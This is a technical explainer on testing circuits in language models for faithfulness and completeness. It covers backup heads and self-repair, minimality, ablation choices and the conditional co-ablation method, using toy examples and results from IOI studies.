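The score of 0.8 for $\{A\}$ shows that the rest of the model can produce 80% of the margin without it. But the test can miss a backup that depends on something else in the circuit. Suppose $A$ and $B$ write nothing without a signal from a third component, $U$, which adds nothing to the output itself. The circuit $\{U, A\}$ has a margin of 3 and a faithfulness of 1. Removing $U$ and $A$ from the model leaves $B$ without the signal, so the margin falls to 0 and completeness is also 0. The circuit gets a perfect score on both measures even though it leaves out the backup. Removing only $A$ would reveal the problem, because the circuit's margin would fall to 0 and the model's only to 2.4.

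Real circuits often contain components like $U$. For instance, the naive IOI circuit contains the S-inhibition heads, which the name-movers depend on. If the backups rely on the same heads, removing the whole circuit also partly disables the backups.

Chen and colleagues describe the general problem in terms of logic gates. In their scheme, inputs to a component can form an AND gate, which needs all of them, an OR gate, which needs only one, or an ADDER gate, which sums their contributions. They derive the smallest set of connections that each test requires when the gates feed directly into the output:

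| Gate | For the best faithfulness | For the best completeness (removing the whole circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| AND | all inputs | any one input |
| OR | any one input | all inputs |
| ADDER | all inputs | all inputs |

A backup behaves roughly like the other input to an OR gate, so a small circuit can be faithful without it. The completeness test does require the backup, but it can be passed with only one input to an AND gate, because removing one necessary input is enough to break the behaviour. $U$ combines the two cases. Its signal is necessary for both $A$ and $B$, so $\{U\}$ alone already has a completeness of 0, although its faithfulness is also 0. Chen and colleagues also report that the OR gates they found in language models typically link several backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often connect paths for different functions that are all necessary.

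Marks and colleagues' results fit this difference between breaking a behaviour and reproducing it. They studied whether Pythia-70M chooses a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "the parents are". Their components were sparse-autoencoder features, patterns of activation that a separate network learns to pick out and that people often find easier to interpret than neurons. Ablating a few of these features eliminated the model's performance. Yet on sentences with a relative clause between subject and verb, a circuit of 86 nodes had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

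Arora and colleagues did better on both scores with a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the same kind of task. They selected MLP neurons using 300 pairs of sentences for each variant and tested them on 40 others. With about 200 neurons, faithfulness came close to 1 and completeness close to 0. This rules out a large backup that can work without any of those neurons, but not backups that share an input with the circuit, as $B$ does in the example with $U$.

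### The smallest circuit and other kinds of minimality

Wang and colleagues call a circuit minimal if every component matters in some condition. Researchers who search for circuits automatically usually want a faithful circuit that is as small as possible instead. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four versions of this aim. All four assume a yes-or-no test of faithfulness, such as whether the circuit's output stays within some distance of the model's.

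| Notion | What the faithful circuit must satisfy |
|---|---|
| quasi-minimal | removing at least one particular component makes it unfaithful |
| locally minimal | removing any single component makes it unfaithful |
| subset-minimal | removing any group of components makes it unfaithful |
| cardinally minimal | no faithful circuit has fewer components |

They illustrate the differences with a small network that receives two bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and always outputs $x_2$. The network combines its components by exclusive or, which cancels two copies of the same bit. A circuit with one component carrying $x_2$ and two carrying $x_1$ gives the right output. Removing any one component makes the output wrong, so the circuit is locally minimal. But removing both copies of $x_1$ leaves the output right, so it is not subset-minimal. Another circuit combines $x_1$ with a component that carries $x_1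 \oplus x_2$ (the exclusive or of the two bits). Neither component works alone, so this circuit is subset-minimal, but the smallest circuit is the single component that carries $x_2$.

A circuit from which nothing can be removed may still be larger than necessary, because the network can produce the same output in more than one way. If all useful components were indispensable, every faithful circuit would have to contain them all, and only the smallest circuit would have no components that could be removed.

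Backups can also make a subset-minimal circuit larger than the smallest circuit. Suppose three heads replace $B$ as the backup, each writing 0.8 once $A$ is gone, and suppose we accept any circuit that reaches 75% of the intact margin, or 2.25. The three heads together reach 2.4, but any two of them reach only 1.6, so the three form a subset-minimal circuit. $A$ alone reaches 3, so the smallest circuit has one component. With a single backup head, $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$ would both be smallest circuits, although $B$ does nothing in the intact model.

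The order in which a search removes components can determine which of these circuits it finds. A common greedy method starts with the whole model and drops each component in turn if the rest is still faithful. If it tests $A$ first, the three backup heads keep the margin at 2.4, so the method drops $A$ and then has to keep all three. If it tests the backup heads first, it drops them all and keeps $A$. Hadad and colleagues mention an order that tests later components first. Since a backup has to come after the component it replaces, this order tends to discard backups and keep the originals.

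By these definitions, the complete circuit $\{A, B\}$ is not minimal. With a 75% threshold, it stays faithful when we remove either component, so it fails even quasi-minimality. It passes Wang and colleagues' minimality test because their test lets us remove the other component first. Two papers can therefore both claim a minimal circuit even if one deliberately includes the backups and the other prunes them.

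Circuits that meet stronger forms of minimality are also harder to find. In a model with $n$ components, the methods that Hadad and colleagues analyse need on the order of $\log n$ faithfulness tests to find a quasi-minimal circuit and $n^2$ to find a locally minimal one. A single greedy pass of $n$ tests can guarantee a subset-minimal circuit, but only if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful. The IOI results violate monotonicity for some thresholds. If we accept gaps of up to 0.2, the naive circuit passes with a gap of 0.1, but the full circuit, which contains all of the naive circuit's heads, fails with 0.46.

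Testing every possible circuit would find the smallest faithful one, but the number of tests grows exponentially, as it does for completeness. Hadad and colleagues instead look for small sets of components from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. Under the 75% threshold, $\{A, B\}$ is such a set, but $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$ are not. The smallest circuit is the smallest selection of components that includes a member of every such set. Their proof requires monotonic faithfulness, and they tested the method on image classifiers rather than language models.

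### Different circuits from the same model

If redundancy leaves a search with several equally good options, repeated searches should return different circuits. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found this for five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a sequence of tokens by copying from its earlier occurrence. The researchers used ACDC, an automated method that removes connections whose ablation hardly changes the output, and varied how common the tokens were in the training data. They ran three searches for each of four frequency ranges and a mixed control, which gave 15 circuits per model, or 75 in total.

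The circuits contained different connections, even when the tokens came from the same frequency range. But connections found only with rare tokens, for example, also helped with common ones. In the four larger models, the connections shared by circuits from most ranges recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the circuits carry out the same computation, and suggest that redundant or compensating paths make many connections individually dispensable. Small differences in the data can then change which of these connections a greedy search selects.

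The experiments support the claim that the circuits are interchangeable more strongly than they support the explanation of why. Two connections may be interchangeable because both are active in the intact model and either is enough, or because one becomes active when the other is removed. Only the second case is self-repair. In both cases, a connection missing from a circuit may still be one that the model uses or could use, so its absence is weak evidence that it has no role.

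### How often researchers test completeness

Nobody seems to have counted how many circuit papers test completeness. Recent papers that do report it often use the normalised score, so they test only what happens when the whole circuit is removed. Marks and colleagues, Arora and colleagues, and *RelP* (2025) all did this. *RelP* introduces a faster way to select components and also evaluates it on subject-verb agreement. Chen and colleagues write that existing methods for finding circuits lack completeness, and Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that many published circuits fail strict tests of whether they are both sufficient and necessary.

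Some researchers check instead whether removing the most important heads destroys the behaviour. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) studied how Gemma-2 9B learns from examples such as "1+1=3" to add one to every sum. They replaced the outputs of six heads with those the same heads produce on ordinary addition. Accuracy on the altered sums fell from 86% to 0%, while replacing the outputs of six random heads made little difference. No backup elsewhere in the model was strong enough to restore the add-one answers. But the six heads could still compensate for one another, since each supplies part of the added one and the test removes all six at once.

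## Why does a faithfulness score depend on how the rest of the model is ablated?

The IOI circuit reached 87% of the intact model's margin when Wang and colleagues mean-ablated the heads outside it. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders tested the same circuit by ablating connections instead of heads, and the average score rose to about 150%. A faithfulness score therefore depends on how the experimenter isolates the circuit, and self-repair is one of several reasons.

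Miller and colleagues list six choices that every such experiment involves. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices. Each choice also affects whether repair can take place:

| Choice | Options | Consequence for repair |
|---|---|---|
| size of the parts | layers, heads, neurons or learned features | a large part may contain both a component and its backup, so ablating it removes both |
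| type of target | whole components (nodes), single connections (edges) or full paths | removing a component outside the circuit removes any repair it could provide, but cutting an edge into a backup can trigger repair |
| replacement value | zero, a mean, the value on another prompt, or noise | a value that preserves the signal a backup responds to blocks repair |
| token positions | all positions, or only those outside the circuit | a component that runs at every position can compensate at positions the circuit does not list |
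| direction | removing information from a normal run, or restoring it in an altered one | restored components have fixed values, so they cannot compensate |
| set | the circuit, or everything else | ablating the circuit leaves outside backups free to respond, while ablating everything else removes them |

### Removing heads or cutting edges

Ablating a head replaces its output for every later component, while cutting an edge replaces it only for the component at the end of that edge. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating the heads outside it. All connections between the circuit's own heads therefore stayed intact, including those that the circuit left out.

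The difference matters if one of those connections keeps a backup inactive. Suppose a circuit for the two-component model includes the edges from $A$ and $B$ to the output, but not the edge from $A$ to $B$. Both components are in the circuit, so ablating the components outside it leaves the margin at 3. Cutting the edge from $A$ to $B$ makes $B$ respond as if $A$ were gone. $B$ then writes 2.4 while $A$ still writes 3, so the margin is 5.4, or 180% of the intact margin.

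Something similar may have happened in IOI. If the circuit leaves out the edges from the name-movers to the backups and the negative name-movers, cutting those edges would make the backups write more towards "Mary" and the negative name-movers write less against it. Miller and colleagues do not trace the increase to particular heads, so this is only a possible explanation.

Cutting edges does not always raise the score. Miller and colleagues also tested the docstring circuit, which Heimersheim and Janiak described in 2023 in a small model with four attention layers and no MLPs. The circuit predicts the next parameter name in a docstring, the text that documents a Python function. When Heimersheim and Janiak resample-ablated the heads outside the circuit, the circuit gave the right name on 58% of prompts, compared with 56% for the whole model. When Miller and colleagues cut edges instead,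 the circuit did much worse with resampled values and better with mean values. Restricting the circuit to its specified token positions lowered its scores sharply, whereas the same restriction raised scores on IOI. The docstring circuit therefore seems to depend on computation at token positions that its description omits.

Bayat Makou and colleagues measured the effect of keeping extra edges in their Pythia circuits for copying a sequence. They started with the edges shared by the circuits for all frequency conditions, then added all the remaining outgoing edges of the same components. This raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest.

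In IOI, by contrast, keeping the extra connections lowered the score. Both results can happen because an extra edge may carry information that the circuit needs or a signal that suppresses the answer. The measures also differ, and accuracy cannot show that a margin is too large because it cannot exceed 100%. Miller and colleagues recommend ablating edges if the circuit is defined by edges, and distinguishing token positions if the circuit specifies them.

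### What the replacement value preserves

The value that replaces an ablated component's output can determine whether a backup responds. Suppose $A$'s output includes a constant signal that a name has been copied, and $B$ writes towards the name only when that signal is missing, regardless of how much $A$ writes towards it. Zero ablation removes the signal, so $B$ writes 2.4. Mean ablation removes the particular name but keeps the signal, so $B$ writes nothing. A circuit containing only $B$ would then score 80% under zero ablation and 0% under mean ablation.

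The choice of replacement activations can also change the score without any repair. Miller and colleagues tested a circuit from Pythia-2.8B that recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When they mean-ablated the whole model, it picked the right sport about a third of the time, as expected from guessing. When they resample-ablated it, accuracy fell to 0%, because every replacement prompt named a player of a different sport and so added evidence for a wrong answer, which is the spoofing that Li and Janson describe. The circuit also scored 0% when they resample-ablated the rest of the model, although it did well under mean ablation.

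On IOI, resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, though the difference was statistically significant only when Miller and colleagues ablated heads. With mean ablation, scores also rose as the researchers averaged over more prompts.

The clearest example without repair comes from a tiny transformer that was compiled from a known program, so Miller and colleagues did not need to interpret its weights. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of tokens so far that are "x". One edge carries only positional information, which is the same for every prompt. The circuit needs this edge under zero ablation, which deletes the information, but not under resampling, which leaves it unchanged. Three automatic search methods recovered the known circuit perfectly once the search and the reference circuit used the same kind of ablation. Miller and colleagues conclude that the best circuit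 for a set of prompts is defined only once the researcher specifies the ablation.

The score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after dividing the circuit's margin by the intact model's. Suppose the intact margins on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's margins are 3 and 2. Averaging the margins before dividing gives a score of 100%, while averaging the two percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged the margins first. On IOI, Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by averaging percentages, and on a few prompts the percentage was in the tens of thousands. A good average can therefore come from many prompts on which the circuit does too well and many on which it does badly.

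### Removing a circuit and restoring it

A researcher can remove (noise) or restore (denoise) either the circuit or everything outside it, so the last two choices in the table give four possible tests.

We can apply all four tests to the small models. $A$, $B$ and the eraser $E$ all write nothing on the altered prompt, which contains no names. The intact margin is 3 with the backup and 0.9 with the eraser.

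| Test | Free to respond | Ideal result | Circuit $\{A\}$, $B$ outside | Circuit $\{B\}$, $A$ outside | Circuit $\{A\}$, $E$ outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| remove the circuit | the rest | 0 | 2.4 | 3 | 0 |
| restore the circuit | the rest | intact margin | 3 | 0 | 0.9 |
| remove the rest | the circuit | intact margin | 3 | 2.4 | 3 |
| restore the rest | the circuit | 0 | 0 | 3 | −2.1 |

Restoring $A$ brings back the full margin, so $A$ is enough to produce the answer. Of the four tests, only removing the circuit reveals that $\{A\}$ leaves out a backup.

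Redundancy makes removal understate a component's importance, but can make restoration overstate it. If either of two components could produce the whole answer alone, each would score 100% when restored separately. Restoration also misses components that work only together with others, as it did with the S-inhibition heads in Vaidyanathan and colleagues' experiments.

Restoring the circuit and removing the rest both compare the circuit with the intact model, but they can give it different scores. Restoring $B$ sets it to its intact value of 0, so the circuit $\{B\}$ scores 0%. Removing $A$ lets $B$ respond, so the same circuit scores 80%. Of the four tests, only the usual faithfulness test, which removes the rest, makes $B$ look like a good circuit.

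The eraser has the opposite effect. When $A$ is restored, $E$ can still write against it, so the margin returns to exactly 0.9 even though the circuit does not include $E$. In general, as Miller and colleagues explain, information from restored components can still flow through parts outside the circuit, whereas removing those parts confines it to the circuit.

### Scores above 100%

When a researcher keeps $A$ and ablates $E$, the margin rises from 0.9 to 3, and the circuit scores 333%. This score shows that the omitted parts lowered the margin, but not that they would compensate for damage. A component that always wrote −2.1, whatever $A$ did, would give the same score under zero ablation.

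*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) reports a large effect of this kind. It studies how Qwen3-4B uses examples in its prompt to label sentences, such as "foo" for pleasant remarks and "bar" for unpleasant ones. About ninety heads, called readers, find examples of the same class as the new sentence and copy their labels. Two dozen others, called brakes, write against the most recent label. Removing 24 brakes raised the margin by 1.39, nearly tripling it, while removing 24 random heads raised it by 0.22.

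Gao and Gao tested their circuit by replacing the outputs of all heads outside it, but only at the last position. Earlier positions ran normally, so the test covers how the model reads out the label but not how it stores the examples. When they kept the circuit's 189 heads and resampled the outputs of the others, the margin rose from 0.55 to 1.44 for labels such as "foo" and from 1.14 to 2.40 for rare words such as "zorp". Random sets of 189 heads lowered the two margins by 0.64 and 0.98.

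Gao and Gao find that the late heads outside the circuit lower the margin on balance, so removing them raises it. They call the circuit complete within the layers that carry out the mechanism. That is reasonable if the aim is to find the parts that produce the right label. But a circuit with more than twice the model's margin does not reproduce the model's behaviour, and the missing heads are part of what explains that behaviour. The excess margin also doesn't show whether these heads have a weaker effect when the readers are gone, as erasers would.

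The result here also depended on the replacement values. When ablated components were replaced with their averages over ordinary text, an earlier circuit of 67 heads had a negative margin and did no better than random heads. Gao and Gao explain that these averages pushed the residual stream far from anything the late layers normally receive. The test did distinguish the circuit from random heads when it used averages over similar prompts with the same two labels.

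### Separating performance from closeness to the model

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, point out that researchers use faithfulness for two purposes. Some want the components that improve performance, while others want every component with a strong effect, including harmful ones. The benchmark therefore scores the two aims separately:

$$
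\begin{aligned}
\text{CPR} &= \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk\\
\text{CMD} &= \int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $f$ is normalised faithfulness and $C_k$ is the circuit a method finds when limited to a proportion $k$ of the model's edges. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is higher when circuits perform better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is lower when their performance is closer to the full model's, and 0 is ideal. In practice, Mueller and colleagues estimate both from ten circuit sizes between 0.1% and 100% of the edges.

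In the model with the eraser, the circuit $\{A\}$ has a faithfulness of 3.33, which is 2.33 away from the ideal value of 1. Adding $E$ reduces faithfulness to 1 and the distance to 0. A method therefore scores better on CPR by leaving out the eraser and better on CMD by including it.

A method does not improve either score by finding a silent backup, because $\{A\}$ and $\{A, B\}$ both have a faithfulness of 1. CMD also does not reveal opposite errors that cancel within one circuit, as they probably do in the naive IOI circuit.

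The benchmark's results also show how much a comparison of methods depends on whether circuits are built from edges or whole components. On IOI in GPT-2 small, circuits selected by a gradient-based estimate had a CMD of 0.03 when built from edges and 0.36 when built from whole components, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. Mueller and colleagues attribute the gap between edges and components to circuit size, since including a component brings in all its outgoing edges. Selecting edges with mean ablation gave a CMD of 0.28. They expected this worse result because the final test used values from altered prompts, as did the selection method that scored 0.03.

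Measuring each edge's effect exactly did not always help. It gave a CMD of 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, where the gradient-based estimate gave 0.16. Mueller and colleagues suggest they may have used too few examples for the slower exact method. They also note that the effects of removing edges one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together, as one would expect if some edges have backups.

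### Different circuits with equal scores

Even with one fixed test, many circuits can score equally well. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched repeatedly for IOI circuits in GPT-2, penalising edges that an earlier search had used. They zero-ablated everything outside each circuit and counted how often the circuit preferred the right name. Two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 edges did so on every prompt but shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the distinct edges across both. Across 20 circuits with an average accuracy of 99.6%, 11 of 7,382 edges appeared in all of them.

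Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that backups and the Hydra effect cannot explain this, because those mechanisms respond to damage, whereas the alternative circuits are already active in the intact model. Their test does not show that the circuits are active in the intact model, because it runs each circuit with the rest of the model ablated. In the two-component model, $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$ would both be 100% accurate by this measure, although $B$ is inactive in the intact model.

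Another of their results is better evidence that the two circuits don't back each other up. When they removed either circuit from the model, accuracy fell to about 46%, close to chance, even though the remaining model still contained more than 90% of the other circuit's edges.

The few edges that the circuits share may be part of the reason. Three of the 11 edges common to all 20 circuits reach 86.7% accuracy by themselves. When Chen, Jin and colleagues excluded these three, their search found no circuit above 80% accuracy for the full IOI task. When they split the prompts by name order, it did find accurate circuits without the three edges. So the circuits for the full task are less independent than their small overlap suggests.

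The three edges form a chain from the input through the first MLP and head 10.7 to the output. Judging by its number, this head is the negative name-mover that normally lowers the logit for "Mary". In the three-edge circuit it receives input only from the first MLP, so it cannot single out a name and should attend about equally to every position. Since "John" occurs twice, the head would then lower the logit for "John" more than for "Mary", and the circuit would prefer "Mary", the correct name. If this explanation is correct, the ablation makes the head produce the answer it normally opposes.

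Removing any one of these edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or more, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. When single removals have tiny effects and joint removals have a large one, the edges are often redundant. However, successive edges in one chain cannot replace one another, so other routes through the model must be involved.

Chen, Jin and colleagues propose that circuits are not unique because many different sets of edges add up to nearly the same result. For example, if ten components each write 0.3 towards the answer, any five of them produce 1.5. There are 252 such sets of five, and some pairs of sets share no components. This is true even if no component changes its behaviour when another is missing.

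How many circuits qualify also depends on what the test requires. Using one search method, Chen, Jin and colleagues compared a loss that rewards only the right answer with one that rewards matching the model's probabilities for every token. The two least similar IOI circuits shared 6.4% of their edges under the first loss and 34% under the second.

The type of ablation made a similar difference when they varied the order in which ACDC tested the heads within a layer. The resulting circuits all had 174 of 608 edges in common (about 29%) when the replacement values came from altered prompts, but 302 of 6,951 (about 4%) with zero ablation.

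Circuits with different edges can share a mechanism, as Bayat Makou and colleagues found with their copying circuits. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three searches for the same frequency range. Yet across the five models, circuits performed almost as well on test data from the other searches as on data from their own. The researchers also inserted the residual stream from a prompt with tokens of one frequency into a run with tokens of another. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted activations at least 94% of the time, so the later layers could use activations from either kind of prompt.

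Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their method could detect a real difference by training small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. The rules used different groups of components, and the method detected this. Chen, Jin and colleagues instead base their claim of distinct mechanisms on low overlap and on how the edges are spread across layers. Their evidence establishes that an IOI circuit is not unique, but it gives weaker support for the claim that the model has many separate ways to solve the task.

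### How much of the variation is self-repair?

Nobody seems to have measured how much of these differences comes from self-repair, but it cannot explain all of them. The compiled transformer's circuit depends on the ablation without any backups being involved, and averaging percentages changes a score without changing the model. Resampling can add evidence for a wrong answer, and leaving out components that suppress the correct answer can push a score above 100%, even if those components never respond to damage. Repair is a more likely cause when an experimenter cuts edges into backups, or keeps backups in the circuit while ablating the components they replace.

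A researcher could measure how much such responses contribute by running the usual faithfulness test twice, once with the circuit's components free to respond to the ablation of the rest of the model, and once with them held at their intact values. The circuit $\{B\}$ would have a margin of 2.4 in the first run and 0 in the second, so its whole score comes from repair. The circuit $\{A\}$, which leaves out the eraser, would have a margin of 3 in both runs, so none of its excess over 0.9 comes from repair.

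## How can a test find a backup that is silent in the intact model?

A backup that writes nothing in the intact model can look exactly like a component that never does anything. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong and colleagues prove this for a large class of importance scores. They propose a test that removes the components a backup might replace and then measures the remaining components again.

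### Why scores from the intact model can fail

Suppose we add an idle component, $N$, to the two-component model. $N$ always writes 0, so the output is $Y = A + B + N$. A researcher who wants to know whether $B$ or $N$ is the backup can take several measurements of each:

| Measurement | $B$ | $N$ |
|---|---|---|
| output in the intact model | 0 | 0 |
| change in $Y$ per unit added to the component's output | 1 | 1 |
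| loss from removing the component alone | 0 | 0 |
| loss from removing the component after $A$ | 2.4 | 0 |

The three measurements on the intact model are the same for $B$ and $N$, so no score calculated from them can distinguish the two, and a test has to remove $A$ to do so.

Gong and colleagues' proof uses a backup that is visibly active. Let $q$ be 1 when the original component is present and 0 when it is gone. The backup has an activation $a_b$, and the output is proportional to

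$$q + (1-q)\,a_b .$$

In the intact model $q$ is 1, so the output doesn't depend on $a_b$, and neither removing the backup nor changing it slightly has any effect. If an irrelevant component has the same activation, the backup is again indistinguishable from it until $q$ falls to 0, when the output depends entirely on $a_b$.

This result applies to scores that treat each component separately, and to backups with no effect in the intact model. Real backups usually have some effect, and a researcher can also examine the connections between components. In the two-component model, cutting only the connection from $A$ to $B$ raises the output from 3 to 5.4, which reveals $B$ while $A$ is still writing.

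### Ranking components by how much their effects grow

Conditional co-ablation starts from a primary set, the components whose backups the researcher wants to find. For IOI, Gong and colleagues used the three name-movers, which left 141 heads of GPT-2 small as candidates. The procedure is:

1. Run the intact model on a set of prompts and record the logits of all tokens.
2. Ablate each candidate alone and measure how far the logits move.
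3. Ablate the whole primary set and record the new logits.
4. With the primary set still gone, ablate each candidate again and measure how far the logits move from their values in step 3.
5. Subtract each candidate's result in step 2 from its result in step 4, and rank the candidates by the difference.

To measure how far the logits move, Gong and colleagues use

$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar v)^2 ,$$

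averaged over prompts. Here $v_i$ is the change in the logit of token $i$, $p_i$ is the token's probability in the intact model, and $\bar v$ is the average change weighted by these probabilities. This ignores any shift that is the same for all logits, since such a shift leaves the probabilities unchanged. It gives most weight to tokens the model considers likely, and the researcher doesn't have to specify the correct answer.

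In the example, removing $A$ makes the effect of $B$ grow from 0 to 2.4, while the effect of $N$ stays at 0. (The actual score squares the effects, so the value for $B$ would differ, but $N$ would still score 0.)

An eraser ranks low on this test because its effect shrinks when $A$ is removed. Removing the eraser $E$ from the intact model changes the output by 2.1, but once $A$ is gone, $E$ writes nothing, so removing it has no effect. $E$ still compensates for 2.1 of the loss. Conditional co-ablation is therefore a test for backups, not for everything that compensates. In IOI, about half of the compensation came from outside the eight documented backups.

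### What the growth consists of

Gong and colleagues show that the change in a candidate's effect is exactly the sum of its interactions with the removed components. Let $L(R)$ be the loss from removing a set of components $R$. The interaction of a set $T$ is

$$I_T = \sum_{R\subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|R|}\,L(R).$$

For a pair, this is the joint loss minus the two separate losses. For a larger set, it is the part of the joint loss that its smaller subsets do not account for. If $S$ is the primary set and $u$ a candidate, then

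$$\text{growth in the effect of } u = \sum_{\varnothing\neq R\subseteq S} I_{R\cup\{u\}} .$$

The identity holds for the unsquared effects. In the two-component model, the sum has a single term, the interaction of 2.4 between $A$ and $B$. This interaction is the same whichever component we remove first, so we can't tell from growth alone which is the original and which is the backup.

Larger primary sets have more terms. Suppose again that $A$ consists of three name-movers that each write 1, so that $B$ writes 0.4 when one is gone, 1.4 when two are gone and 2.4 when all three are gone:

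| Interaction of $B$ with | Number of terms | Value of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| one name-mover | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| two name-movers | 3 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| all three | 1 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| **sum** | | | **2.4** |

A test that paired $B$ with one name-mover at a time would find only half of the growth, and in other cases it could find none. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) describes three input features, each of which improves a prediction by ½ only if the other two are present. One family of pairwise scores gives zero for every pair, and another gives ¼ or −¼. Pairwise tests would likewise miss a backup that became active only after two particular heads were removed. Removing the whole primary set at once includes all of these interaction terms, though terms with opposite signs can cancel.

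### Finding the IOI backups

Gong and colleagues tested whether their ranking puts Wang and colleagues' eight backups above the other 133 candidates. They report the ROC-AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head from the other 133. A random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

| Heads ranked by | Removes the name-movers? | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
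| effect of removing the head alone | no | 0.603 |
| attribution patching | no | 0.650 |
| GradDrop, a correction to attribution patching | no | 0.665 |
| effect of removing the head after the name-movers | yes | 0.758 |
| growth, counting only pairwise interactions | yes | 0.927 |
| growth | yes | 0.941 |
| growth as a ratio instead of a difference | yes | 0.984 |
| change in the head's direct contribution to the margin | yes | 0.971 |
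| how closely the size of the head's output follows that of the name-movers (co-activation) | no | 0.93 |
| attention to the right name | no | 0.96 |

(The paper's abstract gives 0.815 for the best attribution score on the intact model, where the full text gives 0.665.)

If the intact effect is not subtracted, the score is much lower, at 0.758, because heads that mattered all along also rank highly. The same subtraction helps gradient methods. GradDrop reached 0.938 when Gong and colleagues calculated it before and after removing the name-movers and ranked heads by the difference.

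A ranking with a high ROC-AUC can still have many errors at the top when only eight of the 141 heads are documented backups. The top eight heads by growth include four of these backups, and the top 20 include six. The top eight by GradDrop include none.

Two of the best scores in the table, co-activation and the attention score, don't require removing anything. Co-activation does need the primary set for comparison, and the attention score relies on knowing what a name-mover does. These results don't contradict the proof, which concerns perfectly silent backups, but they mean that the IOI backups are easier to find in the intact model than the proof might suggest.

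The ranking by growth depends on removing the right heads. Removing wrong sets of three heads, matched to the name-movers for damage and depth, lowered the ROC-AUC to about 0.40. Removing the S-inhibition heads gave 0.688. Removing one unrelated head along with the name-movers lowered the score to 0.92, and removing four lowered it to 0.74. Removing only the strongest name-mover still gave 0.94, so an incomplete set did little harm. The type of ablation also mattered little, with scores between 0.941 and 0.974 for zero, mean, resample and random-noise replacements.

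Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the name-movers, so their list might favour any method that does the same. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second list from the intact model alone. They selected heads that attend to the right name and copy names, and took the three with the largest direct effects as the originals, which turned out to be the three name-movers. After they excluded heads that were almost as strong, five weak contributors remained, three of which are on Wang and colleagues' list. Growth scored 0.983 against this new list, while removing heads one at a time scored 0.444.

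### Do the selected heads carry out the repair?

Matching a list of heads doesn't establish that those heads compensate for the loss. Gong and colleagues took the top eight heads from several rankings and compared them in three ways:

- They added the heads to a circuit without backups and measured its incompleteness, the difference between what removing the name-movers costs the circuit and what it costs the model. This is Wang and colleagues' completeness test for one choice of $K$.
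- They removed the heads together with the name-movers, and compared the margin on each prompt with the margin after removing the name-movers and the documented backups.
- They removed the name-movers and froze the selected heads at their intact outputs. Any further fall in the margin is the loss from preventing those heads from responding.

| Eight heads chosen by | Incompleteness | Distance from removing the documented backups | Loss from freezing |
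|---|---|---|---|
| growth | 0.236 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| effect after the name-movers are gone | 0.181 | 1.71 | 0.03 |
| co-activation | 0.403 | 1.79 | 1.97 |
| GradDrop | 0.309 | 2.70 | 1.36 |
| chance | 0.499 | 1.24 | 0.27 |

Without any added heads, incompleteness was 0.474, so adding the heads chosen by growth halved it. (The abstract gives a fall from 0.75 to 0.21.) Wang and colleagues' circuit scored 0.300. The simpler ranking, which omits the subtraction, reduced incompleteness further, to 0.181. Freezing the heads it chose barely reduced performance, so as a group they did little of the repair. A circuit can therefore match the model's response to one removal without containing the heads responsible for that response.

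Gong and colleagues argue that their heads are still the better match, because removing them has an effect closer to that of removing the documented backups. The distance between the effects is 0.99 for their heads and 1.71 for those from the simpler ranking. However, it is 1.24 for random heads, so their heads are only modestly better than chance on this measure.

The freezing test is also hard to interpret. Freezing the heads chosen by growth, so that they could not respond, caused a loss of 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the documented backups. Freezing the heads chosen by GradDrop caused an even larger loss, although none of them is a documented backup. Gong and colleagues reply that a large loss shows only that the heads matter for the repair, not that they are the missing backups. That is a fair reply if the aim is to recover Wang and colleagues' list, but the heads with larger losses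 also matter if the aim is to find whatever compensates.

Some of these may be heads that suppress the answer less after the removal, and a ranking by growth would place such heads low. When Gong and colleagues ranked heads by the change in their direct contributions, the top eight repeatedly included the negative name-mover 10.7, and freezing the top eight caused a drop of 1.62.

Gong and colleagues ran a broader test that measured each head's repair by its freezing loss. They removed name-movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads or duplicate-token heads, using three prompt templates for each type, and calculated the rank correlation between growth and repair. The correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.123 (95% interval 0.047 to 0.201). Even for the name-movers, it was only 0.204. Growth may help researchers choose which heads to investigate, but it is a poor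 guide to how much repair each head provides.

### Results in other models

Gong and colleagues compared their selections with random heads in the eight models outside the GPT-2 family. In each model, they took the four strongest induction heads as the primary set and selected ten more heads by growth. They then removed all 14 and measured how much worse the model became at continuing a repeated random sequence. Averaged over six model families, the damage was 6.70 times as large as when they removed the primary set and ten random heads.

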